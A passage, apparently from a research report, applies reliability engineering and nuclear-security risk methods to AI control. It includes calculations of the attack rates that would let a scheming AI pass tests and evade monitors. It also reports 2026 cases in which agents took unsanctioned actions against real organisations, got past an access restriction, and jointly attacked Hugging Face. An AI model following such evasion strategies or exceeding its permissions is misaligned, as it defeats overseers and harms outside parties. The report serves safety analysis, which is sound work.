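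Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to forecast the risk from new queries. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. If 99.9% of queries are at or below τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries exceeds it. They estimated F from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, and the estimate predicted the risk in the other 70% well. This extrapolation is much shorter than the hundredfold ones Jones and colleagues attempted.

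These methods cover failures that depend on the query and on chance, such as giving harmful instructions, inventing facts or flattering the user. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave for later work users who adapt their queries to the model. More recent papers also hold the distribution fixed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probabilities of individual rare events precisely, rather than to forecast how risk grows with scale. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often models use extreme amounts of computing resources on prompts from a reference distribution. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for finding examples of rare behaviour, and defines the task in terms of "a fixed distribution over transcripts".

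Importance sampling might work on an AI that acted harmfully at random, at a fixed rate of 1 in 10,000, provided that the unsafe version produced the same harmful actions and the judge recognised them. It would not work on an AI that chooses when to act. If such an AI never acts on the kinds of query in the test set, every elicitation probability is zero and the forecast has nothing to extrapolate from. The forecast also relies on risk rising smoothly from the worst test queries to the worst deployment queries, but this AI's chance of acting can jump from zero to one on an occasion that no test resembled. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that the judge fails to detect.

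### The probability of perfection

Tests without failure support only weak claims about long periods. The claim that a program has no faults doesn't weaken as the period gets longer, because a program without faults will never fail, however long it runs. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) therefore suggests arguing for the probability that a program has no faults that could violate its safety requirements. Other writers call this the probability of perfection. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) defines a perfect program as one that will never fail in a specific operating environment. It stresses that nobody can be certain a program is perfect, so the claim has to be a probability.

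Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini, in *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, give the formula. Let P₀ be the probability that the program has no faults, and let f be its chance of failing on each demand if it does have faults. Then

P(no failure in n demands) = P₀ + (1 − P₀)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't depend on n at all. If f is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these chances of survival:

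| Demands | Program known to have faults | Program with a 90% chance of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 94% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | 90% |
| 62 million | effectively 0% | 90% |

The last row is roughly the number of flights that Littlewood and colleagues cite for the Airbus A320 family. To be 90% sure from a failure rate alone that a program will handle 10,000 demands without failing, an engineer would have to show that it fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000. A 90% probability that the program has no faults gives the same assurance for 10,000 demands or any larger number.

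Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that regulators would accept such a claim by itself. If the remaining 10% could mean a program that fails on one flight in 100, the public would want some limit on that case. A period of failure-free operation can supply that limit. The engineer doesn't need to know f, because the forecast can be calculated for its worst possible value. That value is somewhere in the middle, since a very high f would already have been ruled out by the clean record and a very low f would do little harm. Suppose a car manufacturer starts with a 50% belief that a system has no faults, and its fleet then runs for a year without a failure. The chance of another clean year with the same fleet is at least 83%. With an initial belief of 90%, it is at least 97%. As the future period gets longer, this guaranteed minimum falls towards the initial belief.

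A single failure caused by a fault reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as an advantage because it matches engineering practice. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers take it out of service, find the fault, and treat the repaired version as a new product that needs a new argument.

### Belief that a model would never attack

By analogy, a developer might argue that a model has a high probability of never attempting harm during the deployment. If that probability were 99%, the risk from scheming would be at most 1%, however long the deployment lasted and however many copies of the model it included. The developer would not need to estimate how often the model would attack or assume anything about when.

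This is only an analogy, and it is weakest when the evidence comes from testing. A clean record raises confidence that a program is perfect because a faulty one would probably have failed. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a program is perfect, or that an AI model is harmless, and then sees 1,000 clean tests. If a faulty program would fail on 1% of demands, confidence in the program rises to more than 99.999%. If a scheming AI would act on 1 opportunity in 10,000, confidence in the model rises only to 90.9%. If a scheming AI would never act during tests, confidence in the model stays at 90%, even after a million more tests.

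A program's faults are also present from the start, whereas Balesni and colleagues allow for models that begin to scheme only in use. The claim about a model would therefore have to cover whatever the model might encounter or learn during deployment. If retraining changed the model's goals, the claim would lapse, and the developer would have to argue it again for the retrained model. One observed attempt at scheming would refute the claim, just as one failure refutes the claim that a program is perfect.

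Since tests add so little, most of the belief has to come from other evidence. For software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources. An organisation may have used the same process to build similar products that proved to have no faults, or its checks may be known to catch a high proportion of faults. Evidence of the first kind builds confidence slowly. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten harmless models in a row, the chance that the next is harmless would therefore be 11/12, or 92%. That calculation treats the models as alike, although a new model is usually more capable than the last. It also requires the developer to know that the first ten would never have attacked, but a record without attacks is equally consistent with models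 that never found an opportunity worth taking. Software engineers face a milder form of this problem, because a program with a long clean record may still have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo treat such a program as having a failure probability close to zero. This works if the new product will fail as rarely as the old ones did, but a developer can't assume that of a model that might wait for a better opportunity to attack.

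Balesni and colleagues describe several lines of research that correspond to the second source, reliable checks. Developers could monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it is only pretending to be aligned, as long as it cannot hide or disguise that reasoning. They could also look for the same signs in its internal activity and validate the method on models deliberately trained to scheme, though Balesni and colleagues say that researchers have mostly not yet validated such methods. Finally, they could study which features of training lead to scheming and avoid them. This last argument works only if they have investigated most of the features that could matter and know that a model without warning signs is unlikely to scheme.

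A claim of perfection is plausible mainly for simple programs. Zhao and colleagues restrict their work to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and a large language model is not simple in that sense. A developer might have a better chance of showing that a weaker model lacks the ability to scheme, which would also limit the risk however long the deployment lasts.

Balesni and colleagues would use arguments about alignment only to support a safety case that rests mainly on inability or control. Such arguments can lower the risk estimate. If a developer could defend a 90% probability that a model would never attack, and a control evaluation put the risk from an attacking model at 1%, the total risk from scheming would be at most 0.1%. If the 90% rests only on a clean test record, the developer has no good reason to claim that tenfold reduction and should still report 1%.

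## How security engineers rate protection without an attack frequency

Engineers who protect nuclear plants face the same difficulty as control researchers. They must show that a site is secure without a credible figure for how often someone will attack it. Serious attacks are too rare to give a reliable rate, and attackers choose when to act. The engineers therefore assume an attack and estimate how likely the site's protection is to defeat it.

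### Interrupting and neutralising an attacker

The calculation starts from a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site has to be able to defeat. It may specify how many there are, what weapons and tools they carry, and whether an employee helps them. Guards have to reach these attackers before they finish, and then they have to stop them. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a training text from a US government laboratory, therefore defines the effectiveness of protection as a product:

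effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation, given interruption)

Interruption means that enough guards confront the attackers in time. Neutralisation means that the guards then kill or capture them, or make them flee.

The training text works through an attack on a pump. The attackers have to get through a fence, an outer door, a wall and an inner door, and then destroy the pump. Sensors or staff may notice them at the end of each step.

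| Step | Time needed | Chance of detection | Time left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 6 seconds | 10% | 308 seconds |
| Outer door | 84 seconds | 60% | 224 seconds |
| Wall | 120 seconds | 70% | 104 seconds |
| Inner door | 84 seconds | 90% | 20 seconds |
| Pump | 20 seconds | 100% | none |

The guards need 120 seconds to arrive, so an alarm helps only if it comes at the fence or the outer door. The attackers pass both undetected with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the probability of interruption is 0.64. The better sensors further in don't raise this probability, because an alarm there leaves the guards too little time. The outer door is the "critical detection point", the last place where detection still leaves enough time.

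The text then describes three improvements: guards arrive in 40 seconds, the pump takes 50 seconds to destroy, and the outer door detects 90% of intruders. Together these raise the probability of interruption to 99.73%, because alarms at the wall and the inner door now come in time. According to the text, the site probably doesn't need all three. Protecting the pump for an extra 30 seconds would by itself raise the probability to 89%, since it would leave 134 seconds after the wall. Cutting the guards' response time by 80 seconds would also raise it to 89%.

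Another Sandia National Laboratories course, *Physical Protection 101* (2008), calculates neutralisation as the number of engagements the guards win divided by the number they fight, with every engagement starting from the same conditions. The engagements may be computer simulations or live exercises. If the guards won nine out of ten, the effectiveness in the pump example would be 58% (0.64 × 0.9) before the improvements and 90% after.

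The two probabilities have to describe the same attack. Attackers with heavy explosives might get through the wall faster and also be harder to fight, so using an average for each probability could overstate the protection. Sandia National Laboratories multiplied the two in class using a crude model of the fight, based mainly on numbers, weapons and arrival times, but it calls this method "now-discredited" in its slides. In practice, analysts in the United States write a detailed scenario for a path and simulate the whole attack.

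A site usually has hundreds of possible paths, and its rating is the effectiveness on the weakest one, because analysts assume that attackers looking for a weakness can find it. Rating the weakest path corresponds to taking the maximum over attack policies in the definition of control safety. Analysts can overlook a path, just as testers can overlook a policy.

The formula for interruption also assumes that sensors fail independently, which is not a cautious assumption if attackers can cut the power to several at once. Sandia National Laboratories lists power supplies and communications among the targets of such indirect attacks. But Yadav, Christian and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-informed Physical Security Assessment for Nuclear Power Plants*, consider the overall method conservative, partly because analysts choose cautious values for each barrier.

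### Risk given an attack

Effectiveness is one factor in the usual formula for security risk:

risk = P(attack) × (1 − effectiveness) × consequence

The probability of attack refers to a stated period, such as a year. Engineers who have no credible value for it can set it to 1, which gives the conditional risk:

conditional risk = (1 − effectiveness) × consequence

If destroying the pump would cost $1 billion, the conditional risk, or expected loss per attack, is $424 million before the improvements and about $102 million after them. These figures can't be converted to an hourly rate without an attack frequency. Control researchers also assume the attack happens when they set both the chance that an AI can scheme and the chance that it will to 1.

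Conditional risk is enough to compare two ways of protecting the same pump. The improvements cut the expected loss to about a quarter whether attacks happen once in ten years or once in 10,000, as long as the improvements don't change how often attacks happen. But the owner needs some idea of how likely an attack is to decide whether $20 million of improvements is worth the money, or whether to spend it on fire protection instead.

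Yadav and colleagues consider four attack scenarios at a nuclear plant, all more severe than its design basis threat. They calculate the chance that each attack, if it happened, would damage the reactor core, with and without portable emergency equipment that staff can connect after an attack.

| Scenario | Without portable equipment | With portable equipment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| B | 24.5% | 3.3% |
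| C | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| D | 18.4% | 13.2% |
| Reported total | 62.7% | 25.5% |

The totals equal the chance that at least one attack succeeds if all four take place independently. A group that can attack only once would choose the scenario most likely to succeed, which is A without the equipment (32.9%) and D with it (13.2%), because the equipment works so well against A. An engineer who looked only at A would conclude that the equipment had cut the risk by a factor of eight, but it cuts the risk by a factor of 2.5 against an attacker who can switch scenarios.

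### The dispute over attack probabilities

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security had to divide money among many possible targets. It adopted probabilistic risk analysis, which engineers had developed for nuclear accidents, and multiplied the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and its consequences. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended this approach in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (2010). According to Brown and Cox's *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), their central argument is that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" between an engineer's 1% chance of an earthquake and an expert's 1% chance of an attack, because both describe incomplete knowledge.

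The argument is strong because a government can't avoid judging the risk of attacks. If it spends more on airports than on reservoirs, it is acting as though attacks on airports are more likely or worse. Stating a probability at least lets others criticise it. An analyst who is uncertain about an attacker's plans can still, in principle, assign a probability to each possible plan.

Brown and Cox reply that a terrorist, unlike an earthquake, can respond to the estimate. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood, and a terrorist who knows the ranking avoids the top two because he expects strong defences there, and the bottom two because he expects them to fail. The two attacks rated most likely then have zero probability. A different terrorist might choose whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, in which case even a random ranking would be correct. The same ranking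 could therefore be right or wrong, depending on how the terrorist uses it.

Brown and Cox argue that even secret estimates would mislead a government if the attacker can learn something the defender doesn't know. In their main example, an attacker chooses between two plans. Everyone believes plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the target has no extra defences. The defender can protect one target heavily, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which reduces the deaths at either to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed and picks the plan with the better chance.

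If the attacker has no further information, B is the obvious choice, and the defender should protect B heavily. But suppose the attacker can investigate B first and learn for certain whether it would work. The attacker then uses B 60% of the time and switches to A the other 40%. Protecting B alone saves 540,000 lives on average, whereas protecting both saves 576,000. The assumptions of the example give these expected deaths:

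| What the attacker can find out | B protected heavily | Both protected lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the last row, the attacker uses A if both plans would work and gives up if neither would. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can protect both targets and expect at most 144,000 deaths. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust choice, which limits the expected loss whatever information the attacker has.

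Supporters of probabilistic analysis can reasonably reply that the calculation uses probabilities throughout, and that an analyst who included the attacker's research in the model would reach the right decision in each row. Brown and Cox accept that such modelling is possible, but they object to analysts who stop at a probability of attack based on their own information. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly practical. The robust choice is safer unless analysts can reasonably estimate what attackers know. If they can, a probabilistic model will make better use of a limited budget, because the robust choice results in 60,000 more deaths when the attacker can't do any research.

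Brown and Cox give another example that is a problem even for defenders who set the probability of attack to 1, if they use the success rate of past attacks as the probability that an attack succeeds.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

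Each group of attackers does better with type B. The overall success rate for type A, in the bottom row, is high only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A, and if this pushes attackers towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. A probability of success "given an attack", such as an average over past attacks, therefore means little unless the analyst also specifies the attacker, as a design basis threat does.

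The probability of success also depends on the attacker's patience. Brown and Cox make this point about terrorists, and it also applies to an AI that waits for a good opportunity. Security engineers therefore have to consider a site's weakest operating conditions when they search for the weakest path.

### Defending against chance and against choice

Random and adversarial risks can call for different defences even when the possible damage is the same. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared the best ways to divide a limited budget among sites, assuming that each extra unit of money reduces damage at a site by a fixed amount. They found that a defender facing chance events should concentrate the money on the sites where it helps most, while one facing an adversary should spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

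For example, suppose a disaster would cause $10 million of damage at the first of three sites, $8 million at the second and $6 million at the third. The defender has 6 units of protection to allocate, and each unit prevents $1 million of damage at its site. A storm would hit one site, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% respectively. An attacker would hit whichever site would suffer the most damage.

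| Units spent at each site | Damage left at each site | Expected loss from a storm | Loss from an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 6 | 5.6 | 8 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 7.5, 6, 4.5 | 6.45 | 7.5 |

The best plan against the storm is to put every unit into the first site, where it has a 50% chance of being useful. That would leave the second site exposed to the attacker, so the best plan against the attacker is to reduce the worst damage until all three sites are equally attractive targets. The last row shows the money divided in proportion to the original damage. Golany and colleagues describe this as common practice, but it is not the best plan against either threat.

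A developer dividing reviewers' time among an AI's tasks faces the same choice. If the concern is accidental error, reviewers should go where they prevent the most expected harm, which depends on how often each task comes up. If the concern is a scheming AI, they should go where an attack would be most effective, even if the task is rare.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Adversarial risk analysis gives the defender a probability of attack by modeling the attacker's decision, instead of asking experts for the probability directly. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, also want to avoid the common game-theory assumption that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, because terrorists and governments try to conceal them.

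In their example, a government decides whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists, who don't know what the government has chosen, decide whether to hijack a plane. A hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without. The government doesn't know how much the terrorists value success or how likely they think it is, so it uses a range of values for each. It also thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces one type of terrorist and a 20% chance that it faces another.

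A computer then draws one set of values from the ranges, works out whether a terrorist with those values would attempt a hijacking, and repeats this 10,000 times. The first type attempts it in 84% of the runs and the second in 39%. Weighting these figures by the chance of facing each type gives a 75% probability of an attempt.

The terrorists' choice also depends on what they expect the government to do, which depends on what they think the government expects of them. This reasoning could go on forever. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the government has no more information to add, and use a distribution that expresses ignorance at that point. They recommend checking whether a different distribution would change the conclusion.

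The government rates each outcome on a scale from 0 to 100, which includes the cost of the marshals.

| | If terrorists attempt a hijacking | If they don't | With a 75% chance of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 72 | 80 | 74.0 |
| No marshals | 28 | 100 | 45.9 |

The government should therefore use marshals. They are the better choice whenever the chance of an attempt is above about 31%, so the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure of 75%. Someone using a conditional analysis would look only at the first column and recommend marshals in every case, even when a hijacking was so unlikely that the cost outweighed the benefit.

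The 75% depends, however, on the ranges the government chose for the terrorists' values, and on the assumption that terrorists choose whatever they expect to serve their aims best. Intelligence agencies may know something about a terrorist group's aims, but developers have much less evidence about the goals of a scheming AI, which by definition hides them. Developers may therefore find the break-even calculation more useful than the estimate. They may be able to show that a safeguard is worthwhile at any likelihood of attack above 1 in 1,000, even if they can't say how likely an attack is.

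### Malicious action in IEC 61508 and IEC 62443

Safety standards for industrial equipment leave attacks out of their failure rates. IEC 61508 requires designers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If such an action is foreseeable, the standard recommends a separate analysis of security threats and refers designers to IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. IEC 61508 does not set requirements for security measures itself, or require designers to estimate the number of attacks per hour and add that number to the rate of dangerous failures.

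Other documents divide the work in the same way. A functional safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry body that develops communication standards for machines, calls for a threat and risk analysis under IEC 62443 for each finished application. It states that its safety measures do not reduce the risk of malevolent attacks, and that they are meaningful only with adequate protection from such attacks. IEC's guidance on combining safety and security, *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation*, includes a separate clause on malevolent and unauthorised actions.

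IEC 62443 has four security levels, which it defines by the attacker that a system should withstand.

| Security level | Kind of violation | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – |
| 2 | Intentional, by simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
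| 4 | Intentional, by sophisticated means | Extensive | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

An owner divides a plant into zones and sets a target level for each. The standard distinguishes this target from the level a product can provide when properly configured, and from the level the installed system achieves. A product capable of level 3 may achieve only level 1 if the owner never changes the default password.

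Safety integrity levels (SILs) also run from 1 to 4, but each corresponds to a band of failure rates, while a security level corresponds to a kind of attacker and has no rate or probability attached. A shutdown system could meet SIL 3 because its parts almost never fail and still be open to anyone with access to the plant's network. The security levels in IEC 62443 are also coarser than a nuclear site's effectiveness rating, because they specify which attacker a system should resist but not how likely the system is to do so.

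### From nuclear sites to AI deployments

AI control can use the basic form of a security rating. A result such as "protection defeats 99% of attacks by this kind of attacker" measures how well the safeguards work if an AI attacks, so developers don't have to estimate how often it will attack. They would have to describe the attacker as carefully as security engineers do in a design basis threat, including the model's abilities, its tools and permissions, what it knows about the safeguards, and whether several copies can work together.

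The critical detection point is useful for AI control too. Suppose an agent can order a bank transfer that becomes irreversible after one hour, and human reviewers take three hours to respond to an alert. Even a monitor that immediately recognises every fraudulent order would prevent no losses. Testers should therefore count a detection as a success only if it leaves enough time to prevent the harm.

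The analogy is weaker because an AI agent usually starts inside the system, as an employee does. Its developer gives it access to code, data or accounts so that it can work. The site's only useful sensors are at the fence and the outer door, which intruders at the pump have to pass. An employee who is already in the building when the attack begins, and has to break through the wall and the inner door, would not be detected in time, so the probability of interruption falls from 64% to zero. With the three improvements it would be 97%, because alarms at the wall and the inner door would then come in time.

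Security engineers know that insiders are the harder case. Sandia National Laboratories includes an insider in every design basis threat and calls insiders formidable, because their knowledge, access and authority let them bypass some of the protection. But the method is best developed for outsiders, which is the part AI control needs least. The course has software for tracing an outsider's path through a site, while its analysts fill in worksheets by hand for insiders acting alone.

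A design basis threat also limits the number of attackers, and guards who capture all of them have ended the attack. An AI deployment, however, may include thousands of copies of one model, which would share any hidden goals. Shutting down only the copy that made an attempt would leave the rest running, so the counterpart of neutralisation is ending the deployment or at least removing every copy's access. An assault on a nuclear plant is also hard to miss, whereas an AI's attempt can fail unnoticed and be repeated, so an effectiveness of 99% per attack doesn't by itself limit the total risk to 1%.

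AI developers can test their defenses against the actual model by running it through thousands of simulated attacks before deployment. This is a large advantage over nuclear sites, whose exercises use guards or soldiers as stand-ins for terrorists. The developer's results may still overstate the protection, because a scheming model might not do its best when testers ask it to attack.

A developer can also limit what the attacker finds out. In the example with two plans, protecting B heavily leads to 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't do research and 342,000 if the attacker can investigate both plans. A port authority can do little to stop terrorists from watching its docks, but an AI developer decides which schedules, logs and security documents its agents can read. However, the developer can't remove what a model has already learned about such safeguards in training.

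## When a rate per action or per hour is still valid

Security engineers don't use an attack rate because attackers choose when to attack. Timing matters much less when harm comes from thousands of small acts or from mistakes, so in those cases a developer can often use a rate per action or per hour.

### Diffuse harm and random samples

If the total harm is the sum of many small harms, then

expected harm = number of actions × share of actions that are bad × average harm per bad action

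Suppose an AI agent approves 1 million small payments to suppliers in a year, 0.1% of them are improper, and each improper payment costs the company $50. The expected loss is $50,000. The loss is the same whether the agent approves improper payments at random, only on Fridays or all in one week, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

Reviewers can put an upper limit on the share of bad actions without knowing the AI's policy. Suppose they draw 3,000 of the million payments at random after the year ends and find none improper. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of improper payments is 0.1%, or 1,000 payments. Applying the rule to a valve test requires the valve to stick at random, but here the randomness comes from the reviewers' choice of payments. The bound therefore holds even for an AI that plans every act, as long as it can't tell which payments they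 will check.

A sample from the first month doesn't give this protection. The agent approves about 83,000 payments in January, and finding no improper payments in a sample of 3,000 puts an upper bound of about 83 on the improper payments that month. It puts no bound on improper payments among the other 917,000, so an AI that waited until February could make all of them improper, at a cost of $46 million.

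An early sample can mislead even if the AI is not acting strategically. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from other safety-critical industries to a coding agent at a generic AI company. They found that ordinary variation in operations can gradually weaken the calibration and independence of safeguards. The share of bad actions that reviewers miss in January may therefore understate the share they miss in June, when the same reviewers have more work.

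A company has to keep records of a whole period to sample it. After the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered misbehaviour in one of its tests in July 2026, it scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A check at the end of the year comes too late to prevent the loss. Reviewers can instead check each payment with a probability of 0.3% soon after the agent approves it, and stop the agent at the first improper one they find. An AI that kept approving improper payments would approve an average of about 332 before the one that reviewers caught, and would have a 5% chance of reaching 1,000 undetected. These figures depend only on the number of improper payments, so the AI gains nothing by spreading them out or saving them for December.

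As with clean tests, the bound weakens if reviewers miss some bad actions, and it doubles to 2,000 payments if they recognise only half of them. Each harm also has to be small, because a sample of 3,000 payments would miss a single fraudulent payment of $5 million 99.7% of the time.

Auditors deal with unequal amounts by sampling dollars instead of payments. If the agent pays out $100 million, they can draw 3,000 of those dollars at random and check the payment each belongs to. They are then almost certain to check the $5 million payment, and a clean sample puts an upper bound on improper payments of 0.1% of the money, or $100,000. This works because every payment has a dollar amount. Reviewers of an agent that writes code would first have to estimate how much damage each change could do.

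Some diffuse harm appears only after a certain number of bad actions, as in the earlier example of a research programme that 500 acts of sabotage would ruin. Multiplying the number of bad actions by an average harm per action makes no sense in that case, because the first 499 might do no lasting damage. Reviewers can still set a limit on the number of bad actions and test whether the agent stayed within it. To show with 95% confidence that an agent took no more than 500 bad actions out of a million, they need a random sample of about 6,000 actions that contains no bad ones.

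### Accidents on long runs

Accidental errors, such as misreading an instruction or deleting the wrong file, don't depend on the model finding a good opportunity, so if a company gives it twice as many tasks of the same kind, it will make about twice as many of these errors.

Longer tasks also give a model more chances to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model used internally, which can work on its own for long periods, had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent. In one case, where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access, so a half-hour test would have missed the failure.

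The hazard rate may also change during a run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake in each of its first ten hours, and a 1 in 1,000 chance in each later hour. Over 1,000 agent-hours, a company can expect 0.1 serious mistakes from 100 ten-hour runs and 0.91 from ten 100-hour runs. A single rate per agent-hour would miss this ninefold difference.

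A developer can correct for run length, as aviation engineers correct for flight length, because the hazard depends on the hours since the start of the run. The developer first has to measure the hazard on runs as long as the ones it plans. OpenAI recommends that evaluations reflect the length of runs in real use. When OpenAI trained its model to remember instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer, so a developer would have to measure the hazard again after such training.

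However, the number of obstacles the model meets may be a better measure of exposure than hours. The model that got past the restriction did so on purpose, to finish its task. Such behaviour depends on how often the model meets an obstacle, and an hour of routine editing may contain none. The developer then needs a rate per obstacle and an estimate of how many obstacles the model will meet.

A rate per action or per hour is valid only for behaviour that doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching or on how long the deployment will last. A scheming AI could make an attempt look like a mistake, so a low measured rate of mistakes doesn't improve a control result.

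### An AI that cannot tell occasions apart

Even a scheming AI may have a constant hazard rate if every occasion looks the same to it. Suppose a developer gives T identical tasks, one after another, to an AI that keeps no memory between them. The AI can't plan to attack on the 500th task, because it never knows which task it is on. It can only attempt harm with the same probability e on each task.

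With s and d again the chances of success and detection per attempt, each task leads to a catastrophe with probability es and to a shutdown with probability ed. The earlier formula for repeated attempts becomes

P(catastrophe) = s/(s + d) × [1 − (1 − e(s + d))ᵀ] ≈ s/(s + d) × [1 − exp(−eT(s + d))]

The approximation holds when e is small. It contains e and T only as the product eT, the average number of attempts the AI would make if nothing stopped it. With s at 0.5% and d at 99%, an AI that attempts harm on 1 task in 1,000 has a 0.32% chance of causing a catastrophe over 1,000 tasks. An AI that attempts harm on 1 task in 100,000 has the same chance over 100,000 tasks, although its risk per task is 100 times lower.

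Within each deployment, the AI's hazard rate is as steady as a pump's. But the rate from one deployment is valid for another only if e stays the same, and the AI may have a reason to change e.

For example, suppose the developer runs T copies at the same moment, and the copies can't communicate. One attempt might go unnoticed, but two or more would give the AI away. The chance of exactly one attempt is

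P(exactly one attempt) = Te(1 − e)ᵀ⁻¹

This probability is highest when e = 1/T, and is then about 37% for any large T. The AI's best choice of e is therefore 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 copies and 1 in 100,000 for 100,000 copies. A developer who measured the lower rate in the large deployment and applied it to the small one would expect 0.01 attempts, while the AI would make one on average. The copies' inability to coordinate gives the developer some protection, because copies that could agree on a single attacker would make exactly one attempt every time.

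Testing gives the AI another reason to adjust e. In the earlier example of rare failures, an AI has to pass m tests without an attempt and then make at least one in n real opportunities, without being able to tell the two apart. Its best rate is

e ≈ ln(1 + n/m)/n

This is 0.024% with 1,000 tests and 10,000 opportunities, and 0.00024% with 100,000 tests and a million opportunities. The developer does 100 times as much testing in the second case, but the AI's chance of passing the tests and then making an attempt is 72% in both.

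The rate carries over if the AI must choose e without knowing the size of the deployment or the number of tests. A developer can withhold these figures from the model, although the model might guess them from what it knows about the company. Even then, the developer could not use a low measured e to report better control safety, because control safety assumes the worst policy. In the formula with s and d, the risk rises with e, so the worst policy is to attempt harm on every task.

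### Clustered failures in 2026

An expected number of failures is valid whether or not the failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure does depend on independence, because ten failures might occur in ten separate runs or all in the same one. Two incidents in July 2026 suggest that failures of AI agents can be far from independent.

In the first, AISI tested seven models on two simulated computer networks and gave them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. That is an average of 0.16 actions per run. If the actions were independent and equally likely in every run, the share of runs with at least one would be

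1 − exp(−19/122) = 14%

If the 19 actions had fallen on runs at random, they would have affected about 18 runs. They actually affected 10, or 8% of runs. The chance of random placement affecting 10 or fewer is less than one in a million.

Part of the clustering comes from pooling different models.

| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Share of runs affected | Share expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
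| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 21% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 3% | 6% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| All | 122 | 19 | 8% | 14% |

The average of 0.16 doesn't describe any of these models. It would change if AISI repeated the test with more runs of Mythos 5 and fewer of the others, even if every model behaved as before. The actions cluster even among the runs of Mythos 5 alone. If they were independent, the chance of their affecting so few of those runs would be about 1 in 3,000.

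Test conditions also differed, because in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. This could produce clusters even if no action influenced another. AISI also says that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents", since most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and some later agents reused what an earlier one had left behind.

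Someone who assumed independence would therefore overestimate how many runs are affected and underestimate the harm in each. AISI also cautions that it saw a few events under very specific conditions, and can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

The second incident involved many more agents. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents (58%) took part.

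This percentage depends heavily on which agents are in the denominator. The 1,200 were the agents that had found a shared message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined.

None of these figures is the probability that an agent working alone would attack. Hundreds of agents switched to the attack after others posted a promising result, and METR found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. If 1,200 agents each decided independently, with a 58% chance of joining, the number of attackers would be between about 665 and 735 in 95% of tests. But a repeat of the real test could plausibly produce no attackers if no agent made the first discovery, or hundreds if one did.

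### Common-cause failure among copies of a model

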